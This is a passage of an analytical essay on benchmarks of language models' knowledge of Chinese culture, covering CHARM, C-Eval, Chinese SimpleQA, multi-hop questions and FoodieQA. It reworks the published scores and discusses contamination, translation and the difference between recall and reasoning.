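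| Model | Global, 7 tasks | Chinese, 7 tasks | Global, 6 tasks | Chinese, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 77.3% | 82.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen-72B | 81.5% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 85.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 62.6% | 47.3% | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 62.2% | 55.6% | 59.5% | 58.5% |

### How much of the gap is about China?

The obvious reading is that GPT-4 has seven points' worth less common sense about China than about the world. But most of those seven points come from one task. GPT-4 scored 98% on the global version of Time Understanding and 60% on the Chinese version. Each task counts for a seventh of the average, so this one contributes

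(98 − 60) / 7 = 5.4 points

to a gap of 7.0, or about three quarters of it. Taking the task out of both averages gives

global: (7 × 84.33 − 98) / 6 = 82.1%

Chinese: (7 × 77.31 − 60) / 6 = 80.2%

and the gap shrinks to about two points.

The Chinese version of that task is harder than the global one. To find the date ten days before January 1, 2007, a model only has to count backwards. The traditional Chinese calendar names years in a repeating cycle of 60, starting with *jiazi*. To find the year five years before *jiazi*, a model has to know the order of the names and count back past the beginning of the cycle to the 56th. Few people could do that in their heads. Qwen-72B did almost as badly as GPT-4, falling from 92% on the global version to 59% on the Chinese one, and 17 of the 19 models scored lower on the Chinese version. The two exceptions were small LLaMA models that were more or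 less guessing on the global one. The lower scores reflect a real weakness in handling the Chinese calendar, but they are a poor measure of how much Chinese common sense English-oriented models lack.

LLaMA-2-70B is another matter. Without Time Understanding it still drops ten points, from 59.0% to 49.0%.

One set of questions may be harder than the other, so comparing two models on both sets is safer than comparing one model's two scores, since a hard set is hard for both models. On the six remaining tasks, GPT-4 leads Qwen-72B by 2.3 points on the global version and trails it by 5.0 on the Chinese one. Applying Miller's standard error formula task by task gives this 7.3-point swing a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way, so the reversal is probably more than luck, though not by a wide margin. The smaller models show a similar shift. LLaMA-2-70B is level with Qwen-7B, a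 model a tenth of its size, on the global questions but 9.5 points behind it on the Chinese ones.

Contamination could distort these comparisons. All of the global questions on time, films, inference and reading came from public datasets, as did some of those on anachronisms and sequences. Together, these make up at least half of the global version. The film questions, for instance, are translations from BIG-bench, a public collection of English tests. In the Chinese version, only the reading questions and some of the inference questions came from public sources, at most a third of the total. Sun and colleagues wrote the rest. A model trained on the English originals would have an advantage on the global version, and GPT-4 is more likely than Qwen-72B to have been trained on them. Some of the swing could therefore come from GPT-4's earlier exposure to English tests.

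Sport Understanding avoids this problem because Sun and colleagues wrote both versions by hand. GPT-4 scored 90% on the global version and 86% on the Chinese one, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 64% and 55%. Qwen-72B also fell, from 93% to 86.5%, but two other large Chinese models, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-34B, lost only half a point each. Each version has 200 questions, so a four-point drop is well within the margin of error, and even LLaMA's nine-point drop is just inside it. This is the cleanest comparison in CHARM, and the English-oriented models scored lower on the Chinese version, as expected, but it is too small to settle much.

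DeepSeek-67B showed the opposite pattern, averaging 75.4% on the Chinese version and 70.4% on the global one, but this is also doubtful evidence that it knows China better than the rest of the world. It scored 22% on the global film questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 60% when it first restated the same questions in English. Using the 60% would raise its global average to about 75.9% and eliminate the gap. The form of its replies probably caused the low score, as with GPT-3.5's 17% on historical errors.

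### Translating the questions into English

Sun and colleagues also used CHARM to test the old advice about English directly. They translated all the questions with DeepL, had the models reason in English, and compared the results with those from reasoning in Chinese about the original questions.

| Models | Global, in Chinese | Global, translated | Chinese, in Chinese | Chinese, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
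| All 19 | 57.0% | 60.5% | 56.4% | 47.3% |
| 12 Chinese-oriented | 62.6% | 63.2% | 62.2% | 47.8% |
| 7 English-oriented | 47.4% | 55.9% | 46.3% | 46.3% |

Across all 19 models, translation raised scores by 3.5 points on the global questions and lowered them by about nine on the Chinese ones. English-oriented models gained 8.5 points from translation on global questions, presumably because they read English better, but gained nothing on Chinese questions. Chinese-oriented models gained almost nothing on global questions and lost over 14 points on Chinese ones. In both groups, the effect of translation was much worse on Chinese questions than on global ones.

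The advice to think in English came partly from how earlier researchers tested models. They mostly used English-oriented models and questions originally written in English, which are the conditions under which translation helps.

It is less clear why scores on the Chinese questions fell after translation. The questions may have depended on knowledge that a model can find only under its Chinese name, or the translation may have been bad. Titles are easy to mistranslate, as the English glosses beside Sun and colleagues' sample questions show. They render a Jay Chou song about nunchucks as "Double knot Stick" and *Life of Pi* as "The Fantasy Drifting of the Youth School". Even a model that knows the film well would have trouble recognizing it from that title. On the Chinese film and music questions, DeepSeek-67B fell from 92% to 38% after translation, and Qwen-72B from 84% to 32%. A human translator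 would have looked up the official titles, and the drop would surely have been smaller.

LLaMA-2-70B's low score might only mean that it read Chinese badly, and the experiment also tests this. Given everything in English, the model did better on both versions, but it still scored lower on the Chinese questions (56.7%) than on the global ones (64.5%), again leaving out Time Understanding. Trouble reading Chinese can't explain that gap of about eight points, though the translated titles will account for some of it.

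Later tests do not all show the same penalty. In *MCEval* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B answered 90% of a set of questions on Chinese culture correctly in Chinese and 86% in English, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 90% in both. These scores are consistent with a set of 49 questions, which would make Llama's difference two questions. *CultureScope* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 did better on Chinese culture in English (74% to 90%, depending on the category) than in Chinese (64% to 76%). A Chinese company's model seems unlikely to know China better in English, and the same model also did far worse on Spanish-speaking cultures in Spanish than in English, so the gap more likely comes from how the test handled languages other than English.

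### Ignorance or poor reasoning?

CHARM's 759 memory questions help show whether a model that fails a question about China lacks the fact or can't use it. They cover the facts behind four of the seven Chinese tasks: anachronisms, time, films and music, and sport. For example, one reasoning question is whether it is believable that the athlete Wang Zhizhi entered the water with very little splash. The matching memory question is which sport he plays (basketball). A sport reasoning question depends on two such facts on average, and a film or music question on eight.

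Sun and colleagues took the 500 reasoning questions in these tasks and, for each model, kept only those where the model had answered every matching memory question correctly. They looked closely at three models.

| Model | Questions kept, of 500 | Failed anyway | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (English-oriented) | 106 | 54 | 51% |
| Qwen-7B | 323 | 117 | 36% |
| Qwen-72B | 402 | 63 | 16% |

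Vicuna-13B lacked at least one necessary fact for nearly four in five questions. When it had all the facts, it got 49% right, which is about what guessing would score, since most of these questions have two options. Qwen-7B had far more of the facts but still failed over a third of the questions for which it had them all. Qwen-72B failed about a sixth of such questions. The real failure rates must be higher, because some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses.

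The filter can also show how much a model's score rises when the questions it lacked facts for are removed. GPT-3.5 went from 69.8% on all 500 questions to 81.9% on those it had the facts for, so missing knowledge explains a good part of its errors. Qwen-7B went from 62.0% to only 63.8%, so its problem was evidently not missing knowledge, and teaching it more facts about China would have done little for its score.

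Sun and colleagues point out a flaw in the filter, which is that it leaves each model with its own set of questions. All 19 models had the facts for only 28 questions, too few to rely on, so they compared the models in pairs, using the questions for which both models had the facts, and averaged the differences. GPT-4, which had been third on the four tasks behind DeepSeek-67B and Qwen-72B, came first in the paired comparison.

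In CHARM, GPT-4 recalled the facts needed for 350 of the 500 questions and Qwen-72B for 402. Where both recalled the facts, GPT-4 reasoned at least as well as Qwen. Qwen's advantage on these tasks came mainly from recalling more about Chinese athletes, films and dynasties, which a translated test can't measure. So the Chinese version's main addition to the global one is a test of recall, even though Sun and colleagues set the questions as reasoning problems.

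The line between knowing and reasoning isn't perfectly sharp. Sun and colleagues read through the three models' failures and found that most were either logical slips or factual errors. The factual errors are odd because the model had just given the same facts correctly when asked directly, then got them wrong in the middle of a longer argument.

Sun and colleagues also tested versions of two Chinese models, Baichuan2 and DeepSeek, saved at different stages of training. Scores on the memory questions were high almost from the first saved version and barely rose afterwards, while reasoning improved much later. The facts are so common in Chinese text that a model learns them early, as one would hope for questions meant to test common sense.

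### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published CHARM scores for models from 2025 or 2026, so the best available evidence comes from similar tests. Chinese models still tend to lead on Chinese culture in *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025), which combines several facts in each question.

In *CARE* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B did best on questions about Chinese things and social norms, but GPT-4o and the French model Mistral-Large did about as well or better on commonsense questions about Chinese culture. *CARE* suggests that people rarely write down their own culture's common sense in their own language because everyone around them already has it. Foreigners do write it down, as when a guidebook for visitors explains that one shouldn't stand chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which few people in China would think to tell each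 other. If this explanation is right, a model trained mostly on Chinese text has no special advantage on the most ordinary questions, and native tests will favor Chinese models most on names and works that people write about.

The current version of *Global PIQA* has the most recent comparison of native and translated questions, and covers 2026 models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has 103 questions translated from English, written to depend on culture as little as possible, and for most languages another 100 written by native speakers. In one of its Mandarin sets, 94% of the native questions refer to something culturally specific. The best model got 100% of the translated questions right and 90% of the native ones. In Cantonese the scores were 99% and 94%.

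The gap is wider than it looks because the translated questions have four options and the native ones have two. Correcting for guessing lowers 90% to 80% but leaves 100% unchanged. However, ten wrong answers are limited evidence. The margin of error on the 90% is about six points either way, and the test's developers warn that the native sets differ in difficulty from one language to another. Even on the native English set, where only 13% of the questions are culturally specific, the best score was 96%. Some of the ten could also be questions on which people in different parts of the Chinese-speaking world would disagree. But the score may also overstate what the models know, because many questions that mention a local dish or custom can be answered without knowing what it is, as with the mooncake passage in CHARM.

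Models have less room to improve than they did in 2024. At least one now answers every translated question in that Mandarin set correctly, so those questions are close to saturated, but there are still ten native questions left to get right.

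## Quizzes and exams: how much of a high score is recall of published answers?

Language models are also nearing the maximum score on tests built from Chinese exam papers. The best known of these tests are C-Eval and CMMLU, both from 2023. When C-Eval appeared, GPT-4 was the only model that averaged above 60% on it. By January 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached 92.8%.

Models may have improved that much because they learned more or because of contamination. Any test taken without a search engine depends on recall, so it is fine if a model can give 1644 as the year the Ming dynasty fell because the date appeared in its training data. But if that data included the exam question with its answer, the model can get the question right even if it can't answer anything else about the Ming.

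### Exams as a source of questions

Huang, Bai and colleagues built *C-EVAL* (2023) to test models on what Chinese users care about, such as Chinese culture, history and law. It has 13,948 four-option questions in 52 subjects, collected from middle school, high school, university and professional exams. Many of the questions have little to do with China. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 32% of the total, with questions on the ratio in which to mix a strong acid and a strong alkali, or the value of a surface integral, that would have the same answers in any country. The humanities, which include three history subjects and the licensing exam for tour guides, make up 19%.

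CMMLU's 11,528 questions cover 67 subjects and also come mostly from exams. Some subjects are specific to China, including food culture, history, literature, driving rules and traditional medicine. The section on elementary common sense is less specific to China, and Li and colleagues describe it as mainly about heatstroke, fire, diet and first aid.

GPT-4 averaged 66.4% on C-Eval, or 55% after correcting for guessing. ChatGPT came next with 51.0%, followed by Anthropic's Claude with 50.5%. The best Chinese model, Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, scored 44.0%. It almost matched ChatGPT in the humanities (47.7% against 48.8%) but trailed it by 12 points in science and mathematics. This pattern would make sense if training on a lot of Chinese text helps a model more with facts than with calculation.

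Huang and colleagues knew that models might already have seen exam questions, since national papers such as the university entrance exam are all over the internet. They used mock exams and local papers instead, mostly from PDF and Word files. They also got permission to use about 2,000 practice questions for the graduate entrance exam that were not freely available. They kept back the answers to 12,342 of the questions, so anyone who wants a score on those has to submit a model's answers to a website, which marks them.

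These precautions make leaks less likely, but most of the mock exams are still free to download, and the original files still contain the answers that C-Eval withholds. The PDF format offers little protection, since a company collecting training data can convert the files to text, as Huang and colleagues did.

### What a score above 90% shows

LLM Reference's *C-Eval* page, which tracks published results, listed 19 models in November 2026, with scores from 42.8% to 92.8%. The top score is DeepSeek's own measurement of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model related to DeepSeek-R1.

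C-Eval has little left to measure at this level because differences between high scores are hard to interpret. The test is large enough to detect them. With 12,342 questions, Miller's formula gives a score of 92.8% a 95% confidence interval of only about half a point either way, so C-Eval could still separate a model at 92% from one at 94%. But the questions that these models still miss may be hard, or they may be badly worded or have the wrong answer in the key. A model that had trained on the original exam papers could even get credit for repeating the key's mistakes.

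If a high score doesn't come from recalling published answers, the model knows most of what Chinese schools, universities and professional bodies examine by multiple choice. The score is still weak evidence about any one subject. C-Eval's average counts all 52 subjects equally, so a model that got every question wrong in the three history subjects and every other question right would still score 94%. A real model is unlikely to be that uneven, but its history scores are better evidence of how much history it knows.

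FoundaBench also mixes two kinds of material, with 985 common-sense questions and 2,369 on school subjects. Only 264 of the total, or 8%, are classed as culture. On the common-sense questions, the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 scored an average of 28.7 points lower on reasoning than on memory. InternLM-123B, one of the two best, got 86% of the memory questions right and 62% of the reasoning questions. Some of that gap may exist only because the reasoning questions are harder and cover different topics. CHARM allows a fairer comparison because its memory questions cover the facts that its reasoning questions depend on.

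Seven models also took FoundaBench with the answer options rearranged, and all seven scored lower. Weaker models tended to lose more points, and models lost more on reasoning questions than on memory questions. Rearranging the options would expose lucky guesses and models that had memorized the letter of the right answer, but not models that had memorized its wording.

### Chinese culture in short answers

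OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions in English and no answer options. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese SimpleQA*, built a Chinese counterpart instead of translating it. They had a model write 10,000 questions with answers, using text from sources such as Wikipedia and the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. Every question had to have a single answer that would never change. They would reject "Who is the author of *Dream of the Red Chamber*?", for example, because opinions differ. The test therefore doesn't cover disputes like this one, which an educated Chinese reader would know something about.

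Automatic checks, some using search engines, removed about 2,840 of the 10,000 questions. He and colleagues then dropped another 3,690 as too easy because five models had all answered them correctly. Human reviewers cut the remaining 3,470 to about 3,000.

The removal of easy questions has a large effect on the scores. GPT-4o was one of the five models, so it had answered all 3,690 of the dropped questions correctly. On the finished test it got 59.3%. If it would have done equally well on all 3,470 questions that went to the reviewers, then its score without the difficulty filter would have been

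(3,690 + 0.593 × 3,470) / 7,160 = 80%

GPT-4o's published 59.3% is a score on the harder half of the questions, so it is a poor guide to how many facts in a Chinese encyclopedia the model could recall.

Models can also decline to answer. The main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Of 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest at 67.9, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k at 65.3.

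He et al. compared the ranking of 12 models on the Chinese test with their ranking on the English SimpleQA. Doubao rose from last place to second, and GPT-4 fell from third to ninth. Scores differ greatly on Chinese culture, one of the test's six topics, but that may not explain the changes in rank. In the table, the third column is a simple average of the F-scores on the other five topics: humanities, engineering and technology, life and art, society, and natural science.

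| Model | Chinese Culture | Other five topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro-32k | 61.8 | 65.8 | −4.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 56.5 | 61.8 | −5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 50.4 | 56.6 | −6.2 |
| o1-preview | 45.7 | 70.6 | −24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4 | 62.6 | −23.2 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 28.7 | 56.3 | −27.6 |

All of these questions are in Chinese, and He and colleagues made them in the same way, so trouble with the language or format can't explain why the American models did so much worse on Chinese culture. In 2024, these models recalled much less about it than about other topics. Some Chinese models also scored much lower on it, including Qwen2.5-72B, which lost 16 points.

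But the Chinese Culture topic does not explain the change in rankings. Ranking the 12 models on only the other five topics barely changes the order. GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus swap places, Doubao is still second and GPT-4 is still ninth. The change must come mostly from something else, perhaps the language of the questions or the encyclopedias behind them. Some questions in the other topics will also be about Chinese people and places.

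A model can score low even when it has learned the facts. Baichuan2-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 26.3 before the training that turned it into a chatbot and 14.0 afterwards. The chatbot left 22% of the questions unanswered, which would account for part of the fall, so it probably hadn't forgotten half of what it knew.

### Facts that a search engine can supply

He and colleagues also gave seven models Google search results before they answered. Without the search, GPT-4o scored 59.7 and the very small Qwen2.5-3B scored 17.3, a gap of 42.4 points. With it, they scored 81.8 and 72.5, which narrowed the gap to 9.3 points and put Qwen2.5-3B with search ahead of GPT-4o without it.

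The test consists of facts that people can find by searching, because two annotators looked up the answer to each question and each had to give at least two web addresses that supported it. If a product has a good search tool, the differences between models in the table may matter much less to its users. Search would help little with customs that nobody has written down, but the test doesn't include those either.

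He and colleagues sensibly tried to keep only the questions, not the facts, out of models' training data, since a test of recall would be pointless if models had never seen the facts. They compared new questions with an existing question database and rewrote any that were too similar. But the finished questions have been public for about two years, so a model released since then may have trained on them.

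### A quiz that was already online

In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used questions that had been public for much longer. They tested six Chinese and four American models on 456 multiple-choice, 144 fill-in-the-blank and 29 short-answer questions about traditional culture. They cite as their source a 2018 file on the website of a Xiamen University college, which was holding a student competition on the subject. They also write that the questions came from GitHub, so there may be more than one public copy. All ten models date from 2025, so their developers had years to collect the questions, and the answers if those were posted too.

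Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got all 600 multiple-choice and fill-in questions right. Even a model with a 99% chance of getting each question right would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of a perfect score (0.99^600 ≈ 0.0024). A perfect score also requires that the answer key has no mistakes or that the model makes the same ones. Memorization of the file would explain the result, but the questions may also be easy for current models, most of which scored above 90% on the multiple-choice part. Kimi-K2 also had the best score on the short answers, 24 out of 29, which fits either explanation. Liu and colleagues did not test for contamination.

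The Chinese models led the American ones by 6.5 points on multiple choice, 10.7 on fill-in questions and 16.4 on short answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may use different training data or emphasize Chinese cultural content more. Contamination could also produce this lead, because a Chinese company is probably more likely to have collected a file from a Chinese college's website.

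The 16.4-point lead on short answers is also less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to fewer than five of the 29 questions. GPT-5.1 got only six right (20.7%), and its score counts for a quarter of the American average because the study included four American models. If it had got 18 right, that average would have been ten points higher and the gap about six points.

Two researchers marked each answer, and a third decided when they disagreed. GPT-5.1 made some real mistakes. When asked for three poems about the winter solstice, it gave one about the Cold Food Festival, which falls in spring, and another about snow on a river. Other marks are easier to dispute because the marking was so strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the imperial astronomers compiled the calendar, the emperor reviewed it and the court issued it nationwide to represent the mandate of heaven. Both researchers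 marked this wrong because it was too short. Grok 4 traced the "eight-legged" examination essay to the Song dynasty and added that the first Ming emperor had promoted it. It lost the mark because of the claim about the emperor, although the reference answer didn't explain where the essay came from.

The settings may also have affected the length of the answers. Liu and colleagues turned off web search and extended reasoning and left each product's other settings at their defaults. They entered the questions in batches for models that could not take the whole set at once, which implies that other models got hundreds of questions together. A model given that many questions may well keep its answers short.

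Chinese models plausibly know more about traditional Chinese culture, because the best of them had a clear lead on the same topic in Chinese SimpleQA. The size of the lead in this study is much less certain. The paper describes the gaps on multiple-choice and fill-in questions as bigger than the gap on short answers, but they are smaller.

### Chains of facts

A benchmark can test published facts without repeating published questions by joining several facts into one question. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* does this with a benchmark called CCMOR. It starts with single questions from Chinese SimpleQA, CHARM's memory questions and other collections. A model writes a follow-up question about the answer, then another about the answer to that, and combines them into one question that hides the steps in between. After human checks, the benchmark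 had 480 questions with three steps and 166 with six.

The paper works through an example that starts from Vladimir Putin:

1. In which year did Putin first become President of Russia? (2000)
2. Which scientist won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2000? (Alferov, Kroemer or Kilby)
3. In which year did Alferov die? (2019)

The combined question says that a scientist won the physics prize in the year Putin was first elected, and asks what year "this Russian scientist" died. The word "Russian" distinguishes Alferov from the other two winners. To find the year of his death, a model first has to work out the election year and the scientist's name, neither of which is in the question.

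The question is in Chinese, but nothing in it concerns China, and a model could have learned every step from English text. It doesn't test common sense either, since few people know when Alferov died.

The example isn't unusual. Only two of the five finished questions that the paper prints as samples mention China. One names a collection of writings, the *Shaohu Wenji*, and asks what year its author's dynasty ended (1644). The other starts with the husband of Hong Kong's fifth chief executive and ends with a head of the University of Edinburgh. The other three questions lead from Neo-Impressionism to the *Marseillaise*, from the founding of the United Nations to Chile, and from a Swedish king to the telephone area code of Richmond, Virginia. Five samples can't establish how much of CCMOR is about China, but they are a good reason not to treat its overall score as a measure of knowledge of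 China.

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest average, 73.6%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 72.6% and OpenAI's o1 with 71.3%. The average weights the single starting questions, the three-step questions and the six-step questions equally. Without the starting questions, the three models are within half a point of each other, at between 71% and 72%. On the starting questions alone, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 77.9%, DeepSeek-R1 75.2% and GPT-4o 52.1%. So by 2025 at least one American model could recall as many of these facts as the best Chinese models, although Chinese culture is only one of the six topics the questions cover.

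Models also answered the steps one at a time, with the correct answer to each step filled in before the next. Gemini-2.5-Pro got 85.1% of the steps in the three-step questions right this way, but only 73.4% of the whole questions. The paper concludes from such gaps that models handle the separate steps well but have trouble combining them.

Some drop is unavoidable, though, because one wrong step will usually spoil the final answer. If a model gets each step right 85.1% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it should get

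0.851 × 0.851 × 0.851 = 62%

of the three-step questions right. Gemini-2.5-Pro did considerably better than that. On the six-step questions, it got 87.5% of the steps, which by the same reasoning should have produced 45%, and it scored 69.5%. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain questions, or it sometimes reached the right answer without knowing every step. For example, a model that has never heard of the *Shaohu Wenji* could guess that the author lived under the Ming and still get 1644. For the strongest model, then, the gap isn't good evidence of trouble combining facts.

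Comparisons between models with similar knowledge are more convincing. GLM-4-air and Gemini-2.5-flash each answered 82% to 83% of the separate steps in the three-step questions correctly, but GLM-4-air answered 46.6% of the whole questions correctly and Gemini-2.5-flash 65.6%. Extended reasoning raised the score of Qwen3-235A22B, a large model from Alibaba, by only two points on the separate steps but by almost 12 on the whole questions. As in CHARM, two models can recall similar numbers of facts but differ a lot in how well they use them.

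Search helped less here than in Chinese SimpleQA. On a sample of 100 chained questions, it raised the scores of five Chinese models or settings by 9.5 points on average. Kimi and Wenxin gained relatively little. Their searches often returned nothing relevant, and they then declined to answer questions they could answer without searching.

Doubao gained more, but its search didn't always produce an answer. One question leads from a Japanese comics magazine to its founding year, 1955, then to an organization founded on May 14 that year, and finally to the eldest son of the person who drafted the organization's founding document. Without search, Doubao identified the organization as the Warsaw Pact, assumed that Khrushchev had drafted the treaty and named his eldest son. With search, it pointed out that the Pact had no single clear author and gave no name. The reply with search scores zero if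 the answer key gives a name, but many users would trust it more.

### How to catch a leaked question

A perfect score on a public quiz suggests contamination but isn't direct evidence of it. Researchers would have to find the questions in the model's training data, which most companies keep private, or compare its scores on questions that could have leaked with its scores on similar ones that could not.

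C-Eval allows such a comparison. Huang and colleagues randomly divided the questions in each subject, published the answers to 1,346 of them for developers to tune their models with, and withheld the answers to the 12,342 mentioned earlier. A model that has not trained on the published answers should do about equally well on both sets. If it scored 95% on the published set and 88% on the withheld one, the gap would far exceed the margin of error of about 1.3 points, and a leak would be the obvious explanation. Equal scores would not rule out a leak, however, because the original mock exams could also have leaked, which would raise both scores by the same amount.

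New exam papers could reveal whether a model is recalling published answers. Chinese teachers write mock exams every year, so researchers could compare a model's scores on papers from before and after its training data ends. They would need students' marks on both sets, in case the newer papers were harder.

Rewording old questions takes less work but is less effective, because the answer stays the same and a model may still recognize the question. Changing a detail that alters the answer works better. In CHARM's question about Li Bai and Su Shi drinking together, a researcher could replace Su Shi with Du Fu, who lived at the same time as Li Bai. The scene would then contain no error, and a model that had memorized "yes" would get the question wrong.

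Researchers can also keep a test private from the start, as with FoodieQA's unpublished photographs. But outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes, and testing a model over the internet means sending the questions to the company that runs it. The questions may not be very private after a few rounds of testing.

Private questions would help separate knowledge from exposure to the test. If a model scored 90% on a public quiz and 80% on an equally hard private one, about ten points of its public score would probably come from having seen the questions. The other 80 could still all be recall, because a private question about which dynasty Li Bai lived under still tests only whether the model has stored that fact.

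## Food: does matching dishes to facts show an understanding of food culture?

Food tests can require more than recall of text, because researchers can show a model a photograph of a dish and ask what it is, how it was cooked or where it comes from. Chinese cooking also varies widely by region. FoodieQA, by Li and colleagues, illustrates this with hotpot, a meal of ingredients cooked in hot broth at the table. In Beijing the classic version is mutton in a copper pot. Sichuan and Chongqing are famous for a broth with chilies and mouth-numbing Sichuan peppercorns. Guangdong has a version with rice porridge as the broth, and Chaoshan, on the Guangdong coast, is known for beef hotpot.

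Chinese writers traditionally count eight great cuisines: Sichuan, Cantonese (from Guangdong), Shandong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Fujian, Hunan and Anhui. FoodieQA adds six more, which *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists as Northwestern, Northeastern, Xinjiang, Jiangxi, Mongolian and Hakka. Most of these categories are places, but Hakka cooking belongs to a people who live in several southern provinces.

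### Does mapo tofu contain coffee?

The simplest food question is what goes into a dish. *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, 2024) takes dishes and their ingredients from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. It sorts the dishes by country and leaves out any with more than one country of origin. The main English test has 1,549 dishes from 14 countries, including 97 from China.

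The model gets a sentence with a gap, such as "Mapo tofu is a dish made with ...", and software ranks all the candidate ingredients by how probable the model makes them. A dish scores 100% if its listed ingredients come first in the ranking. If it has two listed ingredients and they come first and fourth, it scores

(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 75%

The main finding was a bias towards American food. Eight models, all now old, averaged 22.0% on American dishes and 16.7% on all dishes. They averaged 18.2% on Chinese dishes, the fourth-highest score among the 14 countries, behind India, the United States and Iran.

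For each country, three people who knew its cooking also judged the top guesses of the best model, Meta's Llama 3. They accepted reasonable substitutes as well as traditional ingredients missing from Wikidata. On this measure, Llama 3 scored 69.0% for China and 70.3% for the United States, compared with 55.7% for Italy and 44.9% for Russia. Some of these differences could reflect more lenient judging, since each country had different judges, but the scores show little sign that the American bias hurt performance on Chinese food.

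Llama 3's automatic score for the same Chinese dishes was only 30.4%. The two measures work differently, so the size of the gap between them can't be interpreted precisely, but incomplete ingredient lists must explain part of it. The dishes have about two listed ingredients on average. Zhou and colleagues give the example of soy sauce chicken, whose entry may list chicken but not soy sauce, so a model that answers "soy sauce" gets no credit for it.

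One of the researchers checked 500 predictions and found models listing coffee as an ingredient of a Chinese dish, which is where the coffee in the title comes from. Another mistake was Chinese wine in mapo tofu, a Sichuan dish of bean curd in a chili sauce. That is a much better guess, and many cooks do add a little rice wine. Llama 3 made many of these milder errors. When it got an ingredient of an Italian dish wrong, it answered "pasta" 47% of the time, evidently because it linked the dish to Italy and named an Italian food.

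### Photographs that had never been online

Li and colleagues collected FoodieQA's private photographs through a survey on the Chinese platforms WeChat and Douban, in which people also named each dish and its cuisine. They received 502 photographs and kept 389.

The photographs appear in two sets of questions. In the 403 multi-image questions, a model sees four dishes and picks one, such as the spiciest or the one that would suit someone who likes fatty meat. In the 256 single-image questions, it sees one dish, without its name, and chooses among four written answers. Just over half of these are about the dish's region or cuisine, and the rest are mostly about flavor and cooking method.

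| Questions | People | GPT-4o | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 multi-image | 91.7% | 86.4% | 50.9% |
| 256 single-image | 74.4% | 72.7% | 52.7% |

The open models tested, which anyone can download and run, were small models from 2024. They did badly, but OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to the native speakers. On the 256 single-image questions, it got about four fewer right than they did, far too few to count as a difference.

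GPT-4o scored higher on the multi-image questions in English (80.6%) than on the single-image ones (68.0%), but the multi-image score is weaker evidence of cultural knowledge. The person with no special knowledge of Chinese food got 77.2% on a sample of 100 multi-image questions, only slightly less than GPT-4o, so most of these questions can't require much knowledge of China. For example, people can pick the soup out of four photographs without knowing Chinese food. On the single-image questions in English, the same person scored 46.5%, over 20 points less than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's score there is a better sign that it knew something about Chinese dishes.

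Photographs also helped people answer questions about food they didn't know. The native speakers got 81.8% of the single-image questions right when the food was familiar, which implies about 60% on the rest. When the food was unfamiliar and the question gave only the dish's name, they got about a third right. Someone who has never heard of a dish can still see in a photograph that it is full of chilies, and can often tell whether the cook fried or steamed it.

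Li and colleagues tested whether private photographs mattered by replacing them with web pictures of the same dishes in 171 of the single-image questions. Three open models all did better with the web pictures, by 1.5, 3.3 and 4.2 points. Li and colleagues take this as a possible sign of contamination. But the largest gain is only about seven questions, and web pictures may simply be easier. Searching for a dish by name brings up tidy, typical examples, and a phone photograph of someone's dinner may look very different.

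Another experiment gave models the name of the dish along with the photograph. With one set of instructions, the score of Yi-VL-34B, an open Chinese model, rose from 50.8% to 79.3%. It had failed to recognize the food in many photographs but could answer the questions once the dish was named. Idefics2, another open model, scored no better with the name, so failure to recognize dishes didn't explain its errors. A low score on photographs can therefore come from failing to recognize a dish or from lacking facts about it.

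### Why beating people on the text questions means little

FoodieQA has 705 text questions that use no photographs, and on these even Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored higher than the native speakers, who got 56.2% right. The native speakers were answering from memory about cuisines from all over the country, and they got 85.7% right on the food they knew. Qwen2-7B's score shows that it can recall more local specialties than one person from one province. A decent food encyclopedia also contains more of these facts than one person knows, so the score doesn't show that the model understands Chinese food better than Chinese people do.

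The questions also suit a model that has read such an encyclopedia. All 705 come from templates filled in from the table of facts about each dish, and 295 ask for the dish's region or cuisine. One template, phrased as a request for travel advice, asks where you should go to taste a certain local specialty, but its answer comes from the same column of the table as the answer to "Which region is this dish a specialty of?" Li and colleagues count fewer than 2% of the text questions as needing more than one step of reasoning. The people who filled in the table used the web as well as their own experience, and Li and colleagues suggest that models may have trained on the same sources, such as Baidu Baike.

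The wording of some questions reveals the answer. One question is which cuisine Yangcheng Lake hairy crab belongs to. The lake is in Jiangsu, so a model can choose Jiangsu cuisine from geography alone. Another question is what the crab tastes like, and the options are "soft and fragrant", "sweet", "meaty" and "fresh and tasty". The last is presumably the intended answer, but crab meat is also sweet, and someone who had eaten it might well choose "sweet".

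### What gets lost, or given away, in translation

Li and colleagues asked the text questions only in Chinese because dish names are so hard to translate. For example, the literal translation of *fuqi feipian*, "couple's lung slices", makes no sense to someone who doesn't know the dish, and suggests the wrong ingredient. A descriptive translation, such as "sliced beef and ox tongue in chilli sauce", would make the question much easier because it includes the main ingredient and the flavor, which the Chinese name does not.

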